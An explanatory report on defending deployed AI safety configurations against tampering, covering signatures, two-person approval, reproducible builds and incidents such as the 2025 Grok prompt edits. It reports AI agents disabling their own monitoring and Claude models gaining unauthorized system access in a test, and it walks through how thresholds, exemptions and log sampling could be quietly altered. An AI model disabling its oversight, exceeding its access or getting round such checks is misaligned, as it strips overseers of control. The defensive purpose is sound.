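# Protecting the integrity of deployed AI safety configurations against tampering

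## What a safety configuration contains and how it can be altered

An AI service such as a chatbot or a coding assistant runs on a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that its developer sets by training. Training produces much of the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The rest of the protection comes from files and settings around the model: instructions that the model receives before each conversation, smaller models that screen for dangerous content, the scores at which the screening blocks an answer, lists of customers who are exempt from it, and the monitoring that alerts staff when something goes wrong. Together with the weights, these form the service's *safety configuration*. An *artifact* is any single file or setting in the configuration, exactly as the company deploys it.

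An artifact has *integrity* if no unauthorized person has changed it. An intruder, an employee or a careless engineer can break that integrity, often with a very small edit, and users may not notice. Tampering changes the safeguards themselves, whereas a jailbreak is a request worded to get past safeguards that remain unchanged. Most defences against tampering come from ordinary software security: review by a second person, digital signatures, hardware that reports which software it has loaded, and tests against the live service.

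### One request through the service

When someone asks a chat service about a toxic chemical, the service first puts a *system prompt* in front of the question. This is a set of standing instructions, normally invisible to the user, about the model's role, its tone and what it should decline. The Claude apps use one at the start of every conversation, and Anthropic updates it periodically, according to *System prompts*, a page of the company's documentation for its Claude models. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model but not others, such as the one for chats with web search turned on. Product staff usually write these texts in plain English, and changing them costs almost nothing. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could turn alignment methods to their own use, ranks the system prompt as the easiest place for a provider to intervene, because editing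 it requires no retraining. Unauthorized edits to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok showed in 2025 that one added sentence can be enough to change a model's behavior.

Next comes a *classifier*, a model that scores text for how likely it is to belong to something dangerous. Older designs run one classifier on the user's input and another on the model's output. The system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, which Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, looks at question and answer together and works in two stages. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers inside the main model as it writes, scores every exchange. If the score passes a *threshold*, the exchange goes on to a second and more expensive classifier, which Anthropic trained from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The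 system then combines the two scores:

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

That arrangement contains at least six artifacts: two sets of classifier weights, two mixing weights, the threshold for escalation and the threshold for refusal. Retraining a classifier takes specialists, data and computing time, but changing the second classifier's mixing weight from 0.45 to 0 takes a few keystrokes. The second classifier would keep running but have no effect on the result. Raising the escalation threshold until almost nothing reaches the second stage is just as easy, and because it would also reduce computing costs, it might be mistaken for a cost-saving measure.

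Safeguards researchers often make legitimate changes to a safety configuration. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report says the company had repeatedly changed its classifiers to make them more robust and cheaper, and that it generally pays outside hackers to attack the new version before a significant change. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) puts the time needed to adjust a classifier against a newly found weakness at one to ten days in many cases. Such quick fixes are themselves a safety measure, so any control on changes has to allow for them.

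The *weights* of the main model change less often. Training teams produce them, and a released version usually stays fixed until a successor replaces it, which happens every few months at the leading companies. Anthropic's *Release notes* list Claude Fable 5.1 under September 1, 2026. Crude edits to the weights are usually easy to detect. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out that zeroed weights are visible in the file and random noise pushes the model's error well above the values that developers log at each saved checkpoint. They worry instead about a *model swap*, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the approved one. The replacement file is enormous, but putting it into service may take only a one-line edit to the setting that tells the servers which file to load.

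Some customers have good reason to want answers that the classifiers block, so the service keeps an *exemption flag*, a setting that switches the classifiers off for one account. In February 2026 Anthropic reported up to 10,000 exemptions for a single life sciences company and a few hundred for other users. It also did not require classifiers in its product for classified US government networks. Its staff vet applicants by hand, and since November 2025 Anthropic has granted exemptions in large organizations to the individuals who need them rather than to the whole organization. The exemption list has to change whenever a customer or an employee comes or goes, so it may well be the most frequently edited part of the configuration. A single wrong entry lets whoever holds the account bypass the classifiers completely. An oversight can also leave a whole group of users without classifiers, as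 The Next Web describes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Last, the service writes some or all of the exchange to a *log*, and automated monitors read the log and send staff an *alert* if something looks wrong. Security and infrastructure engineers normally own these settings. A sampling rate often determines how much the monitors read. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of how it monitors its own staff's use of its models, with sampling rates that vary widely by type of traffic. Lowering a rate, or sending alerts to a mailbox that nobody opens, removes the evidence of other edits without changing any answer that users see.

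A safety configuration can include more than a model and a system prompt. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026), which studies whether AI graders notice tampering in deployed systems, alters one component at a time: the model, the system prompt, the descriptions of tools the model may use, the documents it retrieves, the underlying software libraries, or a step that rewrites the model's output.

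### Integrity and confidentiality

Information security traditionally aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. A thief who copies a model's weights breaks confidentiality without changing how the service behaves, whereas someone who replaces the weights breaks integrity even if nothing leaks. An openly published model has no confidentiality to protect, but anyone who runs it still wants to know that their copy is genuine.

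Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has been neglected compared with confidentiality and availability. Companies already protect availability because outages cost them revenue, and the research organization RAND has published a framework for protecting weights against theft, but no comparable framework covers threats to integrity. A later RAND guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, partly supports their argument. It warns that weights may be "stolen or altered" and recommends version monitoring, but it then lists six controls for the weights of deployed models and links them only to model theft, model extraction and one flaw in access control, not to alteration. Several of the controls call for encryption, which hides a file from people without the key but does not stop an employee who has the key from encrypting a different file in its place.

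Integrity checks can show whether a change was authorized, but not whether it was wise. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had de-emphasized offline monitoring, the after-the-fact search of its traffic for jailbreaks, because it had not found the results actionable enough. Whether or not that was a good decision, the company had the authority to make it, so no signature or checksum could have flagged it.

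### Hashes, digests and keys

A *hash function* provides a quick way to check whether a file differs from the approved version. It takes a file of any length and computes a short string of fixed length, the *digest*. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same digest, and even the smallest change gives an entirely different one. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Finding a second file that matches a given digest would take about 2^256 attempts, which is infeasible. Two people can therefore check that they hold the same terabyte of weights by comparing 64 characters.

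The digest comparison is exact, so it catches any change to a listed component, even a harmless one, but it misses changes to anything not on the list. In a trial with a small open model, *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* compared the components that a deployment declared with the ones actually running, on 120 examples per condition. A harmless rewording of the system prompt failed the check every time, though it changed none of the results. Two alterations outside the declared list passed every time. One raised the sampling temperature, which sets how random the model's word choice is, from 0 to 0.7 and changed 33.3% of results. The other injected text into the chat template, the fixed wrapper around each turn of a conversation, and changed 77.5%.

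A digest alone is also weak because an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the recorded digest too. *Digital signatures* address this with two mathematically linked keys. The approver keeps the *private key* secret and gives the *public key* to anyone who needs to check signatures. To sign a file, the approver's software computes the digest and combines it with the private key to produce a signature. A server that receives the file recomputes the digest and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches. If even one bit of the file has changed, the check fails, and nobody without the private key can make a new signature that passes.

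With signing, a developer has to guard one private key and the copies of the public key on the machines that check signatures, rather than thousands of files. An attacker who can replace the public key on one of those machines can make it accept anything they sign. A valid signature shows which key signed which bytes, but not whether the key's rightful owner used it. Banerjee and Aarne consider signed checkpoints, with a check of where each came from at every stage of development, the most promising defence against model swaps. They also want companies to regularly compare the weights in service with reference digests. This comparison is much harder during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no stable reference.

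### What a changed threshold looks like from outside

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a classifier's scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 for benign requests, mean 4 for harmful ones, and standard deviation 1 for both. The service blocks every request that scores above a threshold. A threshold of 2.5 is 1.5 standard deviations below the harmful mean, so the service blocks 93.3% of harmful requests. It also blocks 0.62% of benign ones. The table assumes a million benign requests and a hundred harmful ones per day.

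| Threshold | Share of harmful requests caught | Harmful requests answered | Benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 93.3% | 7 | 6,210 |
| 3 | 84.1% | 16 | 1,350 |
| 4 | 50.0% | 50 | 32 |
| 5 | 15.9% | 84 | fewer than 1 |

Moving the threshold from 2.5 to 5 multiplies the number of harmful answers by twelve, but the public would see more than 6,000 annoying refusals a day stop. Users would welcome the change, and the few who benefit from the additional harmful answers have no reason to report it.

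Staff who watch the refusal count would see it fall from about 6,300 a day to 16, which ought to raise questions. But refusals can also fall because the classifier has improved. Cunningham and colleagues report that an early version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of live traffic and the 2026 version 0.05%, and that attackers hired to test the new system found serious vulnerabilities in it less often than in its predecessor. In some tests, the researchers set the threshold so that the system refused 0.1% of a public collection of real conversations. Staff can distinguish an improvement from a disabled safeguard only by testing the system with harmful requests.

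Some quality scores would not change after the edit, because they measure only how requests are ranked, which doesn't depend on the threshold. In the example, a random harmful request would still outscore a random benign one 99.8% of the time. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes a related problem in security classifiers with badly calibrated scores, which can rank attacks correctly on average but still score many of them below the threshold.

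Exempting one account is even harder to detect. If its owner sends 50 benign and 10 harmful requests a day and the threshold stays at 2.5, the exemption removes about ten refusals from a daily total of 6,300. That total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 79, so a chart of totals would not reveal the exemption. Someone has to check the exemption list or test that account.

### Who might tamper, and to what end

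Banerjee and Aarne sort attackers into four groups. They judge states the most likely, given their budgets, their stocks of undisclosed software flaws and their record of attacks on industrial control systems. They consider insiders moderately likely because insiders already have access and know where monitoring is weak, though the risk of prosecution deters them. Terrorist organizations might well try but are less likely to succeed. The fourth group is AI agents with goals of their own. Banerjee and Aarne leave out ordinary criminals, reasoning that corrupting a model earns little compared with ransomware or stealing weights. That seems right for corrupted models but is less convincing for exemption flags. Anthropic pays firms to search for markets in leaked access keys from exempted organizations, so it must think that unfiltered access could be sold.

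As Banerjee and Aarne note, executives and other senior insiders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that should catch them. A safeguard that depends on a subordinate refusing them is therefore weak. There is little evidence about insiders of any rank at AI companies, but cases do occur. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports a criminal charge against an OpenAI engineer that October. A charge is not a conviction, and this one concerns secrecy rather than tampering.

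Vendors also hold part of the configuration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, deliberately run without cybersecurity safeguards for a test, gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Nobody had tampered with the configuration; an outside evaluator's environment was misconfigured. The post also mentions new controls to keep Anthropic employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Defences designed to detect only malicious changes would miss both kinds of error.

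AI agents that can edit code are already a practical concern. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring during routine work. Banerjee and Aarne consider a scheming agent, but an agent that misreads an instruction can delete the same setting.

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two attacker goals, *sabotage* and *subversion*. Sabotage makes a model worse, for instance less capable or more expensive to run, and performance tests tend to reveal it. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker. Its mildest form is a consistent political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because it lies dormant until a trigger, such as a certain phrase, appears. A secret loyalty, in which the model works for the attacker in all sorts of situations without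 any trigger, would be the hardest to find. Banerjee and Aarne think models may become capable of this in the near future.

Both terms describe the model, so neither fits a raised threshold very well. The model is as capable as before and nobody secretly controls it, but a separate safeguard has stopped working. This distinction also affects their ranking of attack routes, which puts poisoned training data first. That order makes sense for an attacker who wants a lasting change in the weights, but changing the exemption list would be far easier for someone who wants answers about one pathogen.

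An attacker could combine the two kinds of attack by swapping in a system prompt that contains the trigger for a backdoor, a possibility Banerjee and Aarne raise in a footnote. The poisoned model would pass its tests because nothing in them sets off the backdoor, and the trigger might look like a meaningless string to a reviewer. People who check the model and the prompt separately could therefore approve both.

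### The path of a change

A change to an artifact ideally goes through seven steps: edit, approve, build, sign, load, serve and monitor. At the *edit* step, someone alters the company's master copy of a prompt, a number or a pointer to a weights file. Malicious employees, misguided agents and attackers using stolen staff accounts all make their changes at this step. Poisoned training data affects a file even before the edit, and if nobody detects it, every later step will protect the poisoned file.

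At the *approve* step, a colleague or an automated reviewer reads the edit and accepts it. Attacks here are as much social as technical. A colleague may approve the change without checking it properly, an executive may order an exception, one person may control two accounts, or someone may hide a harmful line in a long, dull edit. The *build* step then turns the approved sources into the files that servers run. An intruder on the build machine can insert something into those files that does not appear in the reviewed sources. At the *sign* step, an attacker may steal the private key or exploit a signing service that accepts any file it receives.

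Some changes skip the build and signing steps of this path. If staff can adjust thresholds and exemption flags from a live control panel, an edit may reach the running service within seconds. This speed is as useful to an attacker as it is to staff in an emergency.

At the *load* step, an attacker can point the server to a different file, switch off the signature check, or supply an old release that has a valid signature but a known weakness. At the *serve* step, an administrator of the machine may be able to change a setting in memory, send selected users to another model, or rewrite answers before users receive them, without changing the signed files on disk. At the *monitor* step, an attacker can cut the sampling rate, mute an alert, or delete records, and the company then loses its best chance of noticing tampering at the other six steps.

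## Requiring a second person to approve a change

*Multi-party authorization* is a software-enforced rule that changes or access need approval from at least two people. An employee who wants to switch off a classifier then has to persuade or deceive a colleague, and an intruder has to take over two accounts instead of one. Large software companies have long applied the rule to code. AI companies have published much less about whether they apply it to prompts, thresholds and exemption flags. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok failed publicly three times after small changes to its instructions.

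### From proposal to record

Suppose an engineer wants to raise a classifier's blocking threshold from 2.5 to 3. She edits a file in a *repository*, a shared store that keeps every version of every file, and submits the edit as a proposal rather than changing the live service directly. A reviewer sees the old line beside the new one and accepts or rejects the proposal. The repository counts an approval only if it comes from an account other than hers. For sensitive files, the approval must also come from the team that owns them. An approval should cover only the exact text the reviewer saw, and lapse if the engineer later changes the proposal.

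None of this protects the service if she can copy her own version of the file straight to the servers. So a *policy server*, a program that decides whether a request meets the company's rules, has to stand between the repository and the live service. When anyone tries to deploy a file, the policy server checks whether that version has the required approvals and blocks the deployment if it doesn't.

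Some work can't be done by editing a file that a colleague reviews. An engineer repairing a crashed machine may need to log in to it, and the machine may hold the model's weights. In that case a colleague approves the access instead of a change. The engineer gives a reason, the colleague agrees, and the system grants permission that expires after an hour or so. Since nobody has standing access, a stolen password is not enough to get in. The system also records who asked, who approved, when, and for which version, and it must keep that record where neither person can edit it. A stricter design, the threshold signature, requires several key holders to produce the release signature.

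Many companies have a rule that a colleague should review every change, but they don't enforce it. If an unreviewed change can still go live, the company is relying on its employees to follow the rule. That fails when an employee is malicious, and also when an honest one is in a hurry.

### Google's check at deployment

Borg, the system that starts and manages software in Google's data centres, runs hundreds of thousands of jobs, each a program with its settings. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes a check built into Borg that limits what any one employee can do alone. For most of Google's code, a change needs approval from at least one engineer other than its author and from the owners of the system it affects. An isolated build system then turns the code into a program and signs a record of what went into it. When someone asks Borg to start a job,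 Borg's central controller requests the check before giving the job the cryptographic credentials it needs to prove its identity and reach other services and user data. If the job breaks the policy for its service, Borg does not start it, even if the person asking has permission to start jobs.

By default, the policy covers settings as well as code, so nobody can change a command-line flag or a parameter at deployment without review. Changes to the policy file also need review, which prevents someone from quietly loosening the policy and then deploying a bad change.

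Google also built a way to bypass the check, because an outage may require code that nobody has had time to review, and because the check itself might break. A developer sets an emergency flag and must submit a justification. The system then logs the job's details, the justification and a reference to a snapshot of the deployed code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. At least once a day, a separate process compares running jobs with current policies and alerts the owners of any that don't comply, including those deployed with the emergency flag.

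An override therefore leaves a good record, but people have to follow up on it. Google gives no deadline for removing an unreviewed job and no rule that a second person must approve its code afterwards. A stricter system could stop the job after a day unless a reviewer had accepted the snapshot. The version that Google sells to cloud customers records every override in the audit log, even if the deployment would have passed the policy, according to Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*.

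The exceptions are more of a problem for an AI company. Services without sensitive data can have a looser policy or none, and in rare cases a service with a good reason can opt out of the blocking. Google also says that human review before deployment does not suit the iterative development of machine-learning code, and that it uses alternative controls there, which it does not describe. Retraining a classifier is that kind of work. A reviewer can't read a few billion weights, and can judge only where they came from and how they performed in tests. Google's rule also covers only settings that staff supply at deployment, so a threshold that a running service reads from a database or control panel would need a separate approval step for later changes.

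### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic called for multi-party authorization in a July 2023 post, *Frontier Model Security*. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described the controls it had put in place for the release of Claude Opus 4. Any employee who needs access to model weights has to authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get authorization from a second person at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically.

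A second control covers changes to code repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure. Anthropic requires additional reviews for some of these changes, assigns the most critical files to designated teams, and accepts only cryptographically signed commits (recorded changes). To keep work moving, staff use Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Cloud partners that host the models must have equivalent controls, including multi-party code review and access approval.

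Anthropic designed these measures mainly to prevent theft. Its announcement describes the first control as "two-party authorization for model weight access" and says that the company's security controls focus on protecting the weights. Replacing a weights file would probably require the same access as copying it, so the control should hinder both. It would not hinder someone who edits the setting that determines which file the servers load, unless that setting is in one of the protected repositories.

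| Control | Reading the weights | Changing the weights | Changing prompts and thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: two-party access | Yes | Probably, where a change needs the same access | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic: change management | No | Partly: extra review of some changes | Only if they are in the protected repositories |
| Google: check at deployment | Indirectly, by denying credentials to unapproved software | Not addressed | Yes by default, if supplied at deployment |

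Anthropic may well have two-person rules for prompts and thresholds that it has not described. The same 2025 report explains how the company vets customers who want an exemption from the classifiers, but not how many employees are needed to enter one. It also lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as unfinished work, so some staff or systems could get around the controls then. Anthropic placed its most capable insiders outside the scope of these protections.

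### Grok in 2025

Grok answers questions on the social network X when users tag it. In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users noticed a new line in its system prompt: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Musk founded xAI and owns X. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder who led engineering, replied that an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation, believing it would help. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), he also said that xAI reverted the line as soon as people pointed it out, that Musk "was not involved at any point" and that "the system is working as it should".

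Babuschkin's account suggests that xAI relied on custom to stop employees from changing the prompt alone, and that this employee had not followed it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes him saying that the employee, who had come from OpenAI, "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that he wished the person had talked to him or asked for confirmation first. It is fairly safe to infer that no software blocked the edit, since it reached users. The Independent also quotes Babuschkin saying "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason", by which he meant that xAI does not hide them. A company can let everyone read its prompts and still prevent one person from editing them alone, but xAI seems not to have done so.

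On May 14, 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence behind it, in reply to unrelated questions, such as one about a baseball player's salary. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement from the next day, which said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on the 14th. The modification directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and the person who made it had circumvented xAI's "existing code review process for prompt changes". xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

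xAI did not say who made the edit, what it contained or how the person got past the review. Nor did it say what happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. Outsiders tried to fill the gaps. A University of Maryland professor, Golbeck, told Newsday it seemed clear that someone had hard-coded the answer and made a mistake, so that it came up far too often. Grok told users that its prompt asked it to accept the claim as real, but *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* rightly warns that chatbots make such things up. Many people suspected Musk, who had promoted similar claims himself. That suspicion rests on motive and on the February case, and nobody has published direct evidence for it. xAI's second remedy does carry one admission. A company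 has to promise that employees will be unable to change a prompt without review only if, until then, at least one of them was able to.

The July failure was worse. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's home. xAI apologized and blamed an update to a "code path upstream" of the bot, which it said was independent of the language model. The update, which went live at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, gave the model a set of deprecated instructions, meaning old ones no longer intended for use. *Groks instructies*, a Dutch page that reproduces xAI's whole statement, lists them. xAI's engineers traced the behaviour to three lines by running the bot with and without particular instructions. Those lines instructed Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was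 answering, and to reply "just like a human". xAI said that together they made Grok echo any extremist views already in a thread. Staff noticed bad replies on the morning of July 8 and disabled the bot at 3:13 PM, about 16 hours after the update.

Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, later told members of Congress that the failure was "a bug, plain and simple", according to Jewish Insider. She said that nobody had altered the model's parameters or training and that the fault lay in the layer connecting the bot to X. On her account, nobody tampered with the system deliberately. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had made another change a few days earlier, over the July 4 weekend, adding a line to its public prompt that told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. xAI did not mention that edit in its statement and never called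 it unauthorized. The edit may have contributed to the failure, but xAI has published no test that would separate its effect from that of the old instructions.

### What xAI's remedies could have prevented

Publishing the prompts would not have prevented any of the three incidents. In February users could already read the prompt, but they caught the edit only after it had taken effect. People can comment on GitHub, but no deployment waits for their comments. An employee who edits the live prompt directly can leave the public copy unchanged, and readers of that copy can't tell whether it is the one running. In July the harmful lines came in through code, and the weekend edit went ahead even though it was public.

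Publishing prompts is better at exposing deliberate, authorized changes to scrutiny. A week after the July failure, xAI changed Grok's prompt to try to stop it from looking up the company's or Musk's views before giving its own, and Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, could link to the exact change on GitHub. But a prompt is only one way to steer a model. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points to tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major spreaders of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder infers that xAI may have used other means, such as further training, but ordinary variation between model versions could also explain the difference.

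The extra checks are the right remedy for the February and May cases. If software had enforced them on every route to the live prompt, the person behind each edit would have needed an accomplice or a careless reviewer. The checks may not have helped in July. xAI has not said whether anyone reviewed the upstream update, and a reviewer could have read every changed line of code without seeing the old instructions that the update would switch back on. To catch that, a reviewer needs to see the complete text the model will receive, before and after the change.

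Both xAI and its critics also consider testing before release important. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, Rosen, Lankford and colleagues (2025) asked the company whether its evaluations before the May 14 and July 4 updates had shown signs of antisemitism. The May edit, made in the middle of the night without review, presumably skipped evaluation too. xAI says it tests the bot from end to end before releasing changes, so in July those tests either did not cover the upstream update or missed the problem.

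A monitoring team can shorten an incident but not prevent it. xAI promised one in May, but the July update ran through the night, and xAI did not say whether the team was on duty. Several more hours passed between the first sightings of the problem in the morning and the shutdown in mid-afternoon, so some of the delay came from deciding what to do.

### Where a second approval fails

An approval proves only that a second account accepted a change. The reviewer may have been tired, busy or inclined to trust a colleague, and an edit to a classifier's threshold can look trivial even if it disables most of the classifier's protection. It would help if the repository ran a fixed set of harmful requests against the old and new settings and showed both results next to the edit. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but its approval is much weaker evidence of safety if an attacker could test the change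 on the same reviewer beforehand.

Collusion is harder to estimate, but the risk depends partly on how many people have authority over the classifier settings. Suppose that each account with that authority has a 1% chance each year (an invented figure) of falling into the wrong hands, independently of the others. With 100 accounts, the chance that at least one does is 63%, and the chance that at least two do is 26%. With 10 accounts, the chances are 9.6% and 0.4%. A two-person rule is therefore far more effective when few people can propose and approve changes, which is a reason to assign critical files to small teams, as Anthropic does. Independence is the weak assumption here, because one phishing campaign can catch several members of a team, and a person who controls two accounts needs no accomplice.

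Routes that bypass the repository are probably the most common gap in an approval requirement. Customer support may grant exemptions through an internal web page, and operations staff may adjust sampling rates from a dashboard. Rules written for code changes will miss both. xAI's promise in May covered prompts but not exemptions or thresholds, and the July failure came through yet another route. A company has to list every place from which a person or program can alter the running service, then require the same approval at each one or close it.

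Software can require a second person to approve a chief executive's change, but it can't make that person free to refuse. An executive who meets a refusal can find a more willing subordinate or order a change to the policy. When the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI in July 2025, ten House Democrats asked in a letter whether Musk could "unilaterally access, modify, or influence" the version of Grok that the military would use, Jewish Insider reported. The letter is not evidence that he used such power. If he did have the authority to order an edit, multi-party authorization would have treated it as legitimate.

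Even then the rule has some value, because it turns a private order into a recorded one that at least one other person knows about. Some people will refuse to approve an order they would otherwise have quietly tolerated. Google's practice of alerting two separate teams to an override goes a little further, since one compliant manager can't keep the override secret. But both teams answer to the same leadership. The record helps against those leaders mainly if someone outside the chain of command, such as a board member or an auditor, receives it automatically.

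### Review and speed

Safeguards researchers reasonably object that waiting for a reviewer gives people more time to use a newly published jailbreak. At Anthropic, staff may respond to a jailbreak by generating many similar attacks and training a classifier on them, which takes days, so an extra hour for review hardly matters. The delay matters more for stopgaps that a company can apply in minutes, such as lowering a threshold or suspending an account.

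Those stopgaps mostly make the service stricter, whereas a saboteur usually wants to make it looser, so the policy server can apply different approval rules to the two kinds of change. One person on call could immediately lower the blocking threshold, remove an exemption or raise a sampling rate, and a colleague would review the change the next day. Raising the threshold or granting an exemption would still require two people to approve it first. Anthropic's exemptions already allow for this kind of tightening, since the company reserves the right to turn the classifiers back on for an exempt customer if it finds misuse.

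Tightening the threshold blocks more benign requests. In the invented example used earlier, lowering it from 2.5 to 2 raises the share of harmful requests caught from 93.3% to 97.7%, but it raises benign refusals from about 6,200 a day to 22,750. A malicious or panicked employee could lower it far enough to block nearly everyone. The system should therefore limit how far one person can move the value, and the change should lapse after a day unless a second person confirms it. The policy server also has to compare each new value with the last one that two people approved, not with the current one. Otherwise an employee could lower the threshold to 2 and then "restore" it to 3, and each step would look like routine emergency work.

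The scheme works for numbers and lists, where software can tell which direction is stricter. Software can't tell this for a retrained classifier, which may block the new jailbreak but miss several old ones, or for a prompt written in plain English. A sentence added to a prompt might forbid something or, as in Grok's case, insert a political message. Prompt edits and new classifiers should therefore always need two people, but whoever is on call should be able to act alone to restore the last approved version or switch off the feature.

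## Tracing a deployed file back to its approved source

Reviewers approve *source*, which may be program code, a settings file or a prompt in plain English. After approval, a build system collects the source, downloads the libraries it needs, translates the code into processor instructions and packs everything into the file that servers run. Tampering during the build leaves the source unchanged, so the reviewers would see nothing wrong.

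To catch this, a company can repeat the build on another machine and compare the two files. The comparison works only if the build is *reproducible*, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output, bit for bit. If repeating the build would cost too much, the company can rely on *provenance*, a signed record of which sources, tools and build system produced a file. An AI company can rebuild most of the files in its service, but it has to rely on provenance for the weights of a large model.

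### SolarWinds: clean source, altered product

In 2020, SolarWinds shipped updates to its network-monitoring software, Orion, that contained a backdoor. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence, had installed a program on the system that built Orion. The security company CrowdStrike analysed the program in 2021 and named it Sunspot. When the compiler started work on Orion, Sunspot replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, then restored the original after the compiler had finished. It checked the original's digest before replacing it, presumably because a mismatched file could have caused a build error and exposed the intruders.

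SolarWinds then signed the updates with its real key. By the company's count, fewer than 18,000 customers installed them. The security company FireEye found the backdoor about nine months later, in December 2020.

A second build, on a machine the intruders did not control, would have revealed the tampering by producing a file with a different digest. Having a second person review every edit would not have helped, since the repository was clean. Customers who checked the signature found it valid, and anyone who searched the source folder on the build machine after the build would have found the right file.

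### How to make a build repeatable

In *reproduce.debian.net*, a May 2026 talk on the Linux distribution Debian, Levsen (2026) defines a reproducible build as one that any party can recreate bit by bit, given the same source, build environment and instructions. Most ordinary builds fail that test for mundane reasons. To pass it, engineers have to keep the inputs constant by naming each library by its digest instead of requesting the latest version. They also have to keep the tools constant, because a newer compiler may translate the same code differently.

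Developers then remove unnecessary variation from the build. Many build tools write the current time into their output, so two builds a minute apart differ. Levsen's list of common causes emphasizes these timestamps and also includes build paths, the names of the folders where the build took place. Operating systems may also list the files in a folder in different orders, and a tool that packs them in that order will produce different archives. The usual remedies are to replace the current time with the date of the last source change and to sort the files by name.

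Finally, someone else repeats the build and compares digests. If they match, an attacker would have had to alter both builds in exactly the same way to go undetected. That is hard if different people run the two machines, but much easier if one administrator's password gives access to both. If the digests differ, engineers can use a tool such as diffoscope to locate the difference.

Debian can now reproduce most of its packages. When it builds a package, it records the exact versions of the tools present, and a separate service uses that record to recreate the environment and repeat the build. Levsen reports that, for the upcoming release, forky, 97.2% of packages for ordinary PC processors and 98.3% of those that run on any processor are reproducible. The Reproducible Builds project runs a harsher test that deliberately varies the build conditions, and 95.4% of packages for PC processors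 pass. In May 2026, Debian began blocking new packages that cannot be reproduced and existing ones that stop being reproducible (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Gevers added soon afterwards that maintainers could ask for exceptions.

Even a few exceptions matter, because an attacker can choose which package to tamper with. Coverage is also lower for some of the files that people install most urgently. Levsen reports 82.7% coverage for security updates to Debian's current stable release on PC processors, although only 15 source packages account for the failures.

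Python, the language used for much AI software, is far behind. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues studied 12,180 popular releases and found that one automatic rebuilding tool produced an identical package in 15.4% of its rebuilds and another in 19.1% (summarized in the July report of Reproducible Builds, 2026). They then wrote a program that removes differences its rules define as harmless before comparing packages. It accepted 60.2% of the first tool's rebuilds from equivalent source and 78.9% of the second's. This helps, but anyone who relies on the program has to trust its rules, and an attacker will look for a harmful change that those rules ignore.

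Some builds also stop being repeatable with age. The same July report describes an attempt to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the F-Droid app store had once confirmed as reproducible. Only 83% still built, and 94% of those came out identical. Most of the failed builds were due to a missing library. A company that may need to investigate an old release should keep copies of every library and tool used to build it.

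### What a provenance record contains

Provenance needs a standard format so that a program can check it. One such format comes from in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about software. The *Statement layer specification* gives each statement a type, a *subject* (the files it concerns, each with its digest), a *predicate type* (the kind of claim it makes) and a *predicate* (the claim itself). Software matches the statement to a file only by digest, so renaming the file doesn't affect the match. A signed envelope around the statement shows who issued it.

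Claims about builds usually use a predicate from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software on its way from source to user. The table shows the main fields for a hypothetical job that compresses a safety classifier.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Subject | The compressed classifier file and its digest |
| Build type | "Compress a classifier to 8-bit numbers", with a link to the full procedure |
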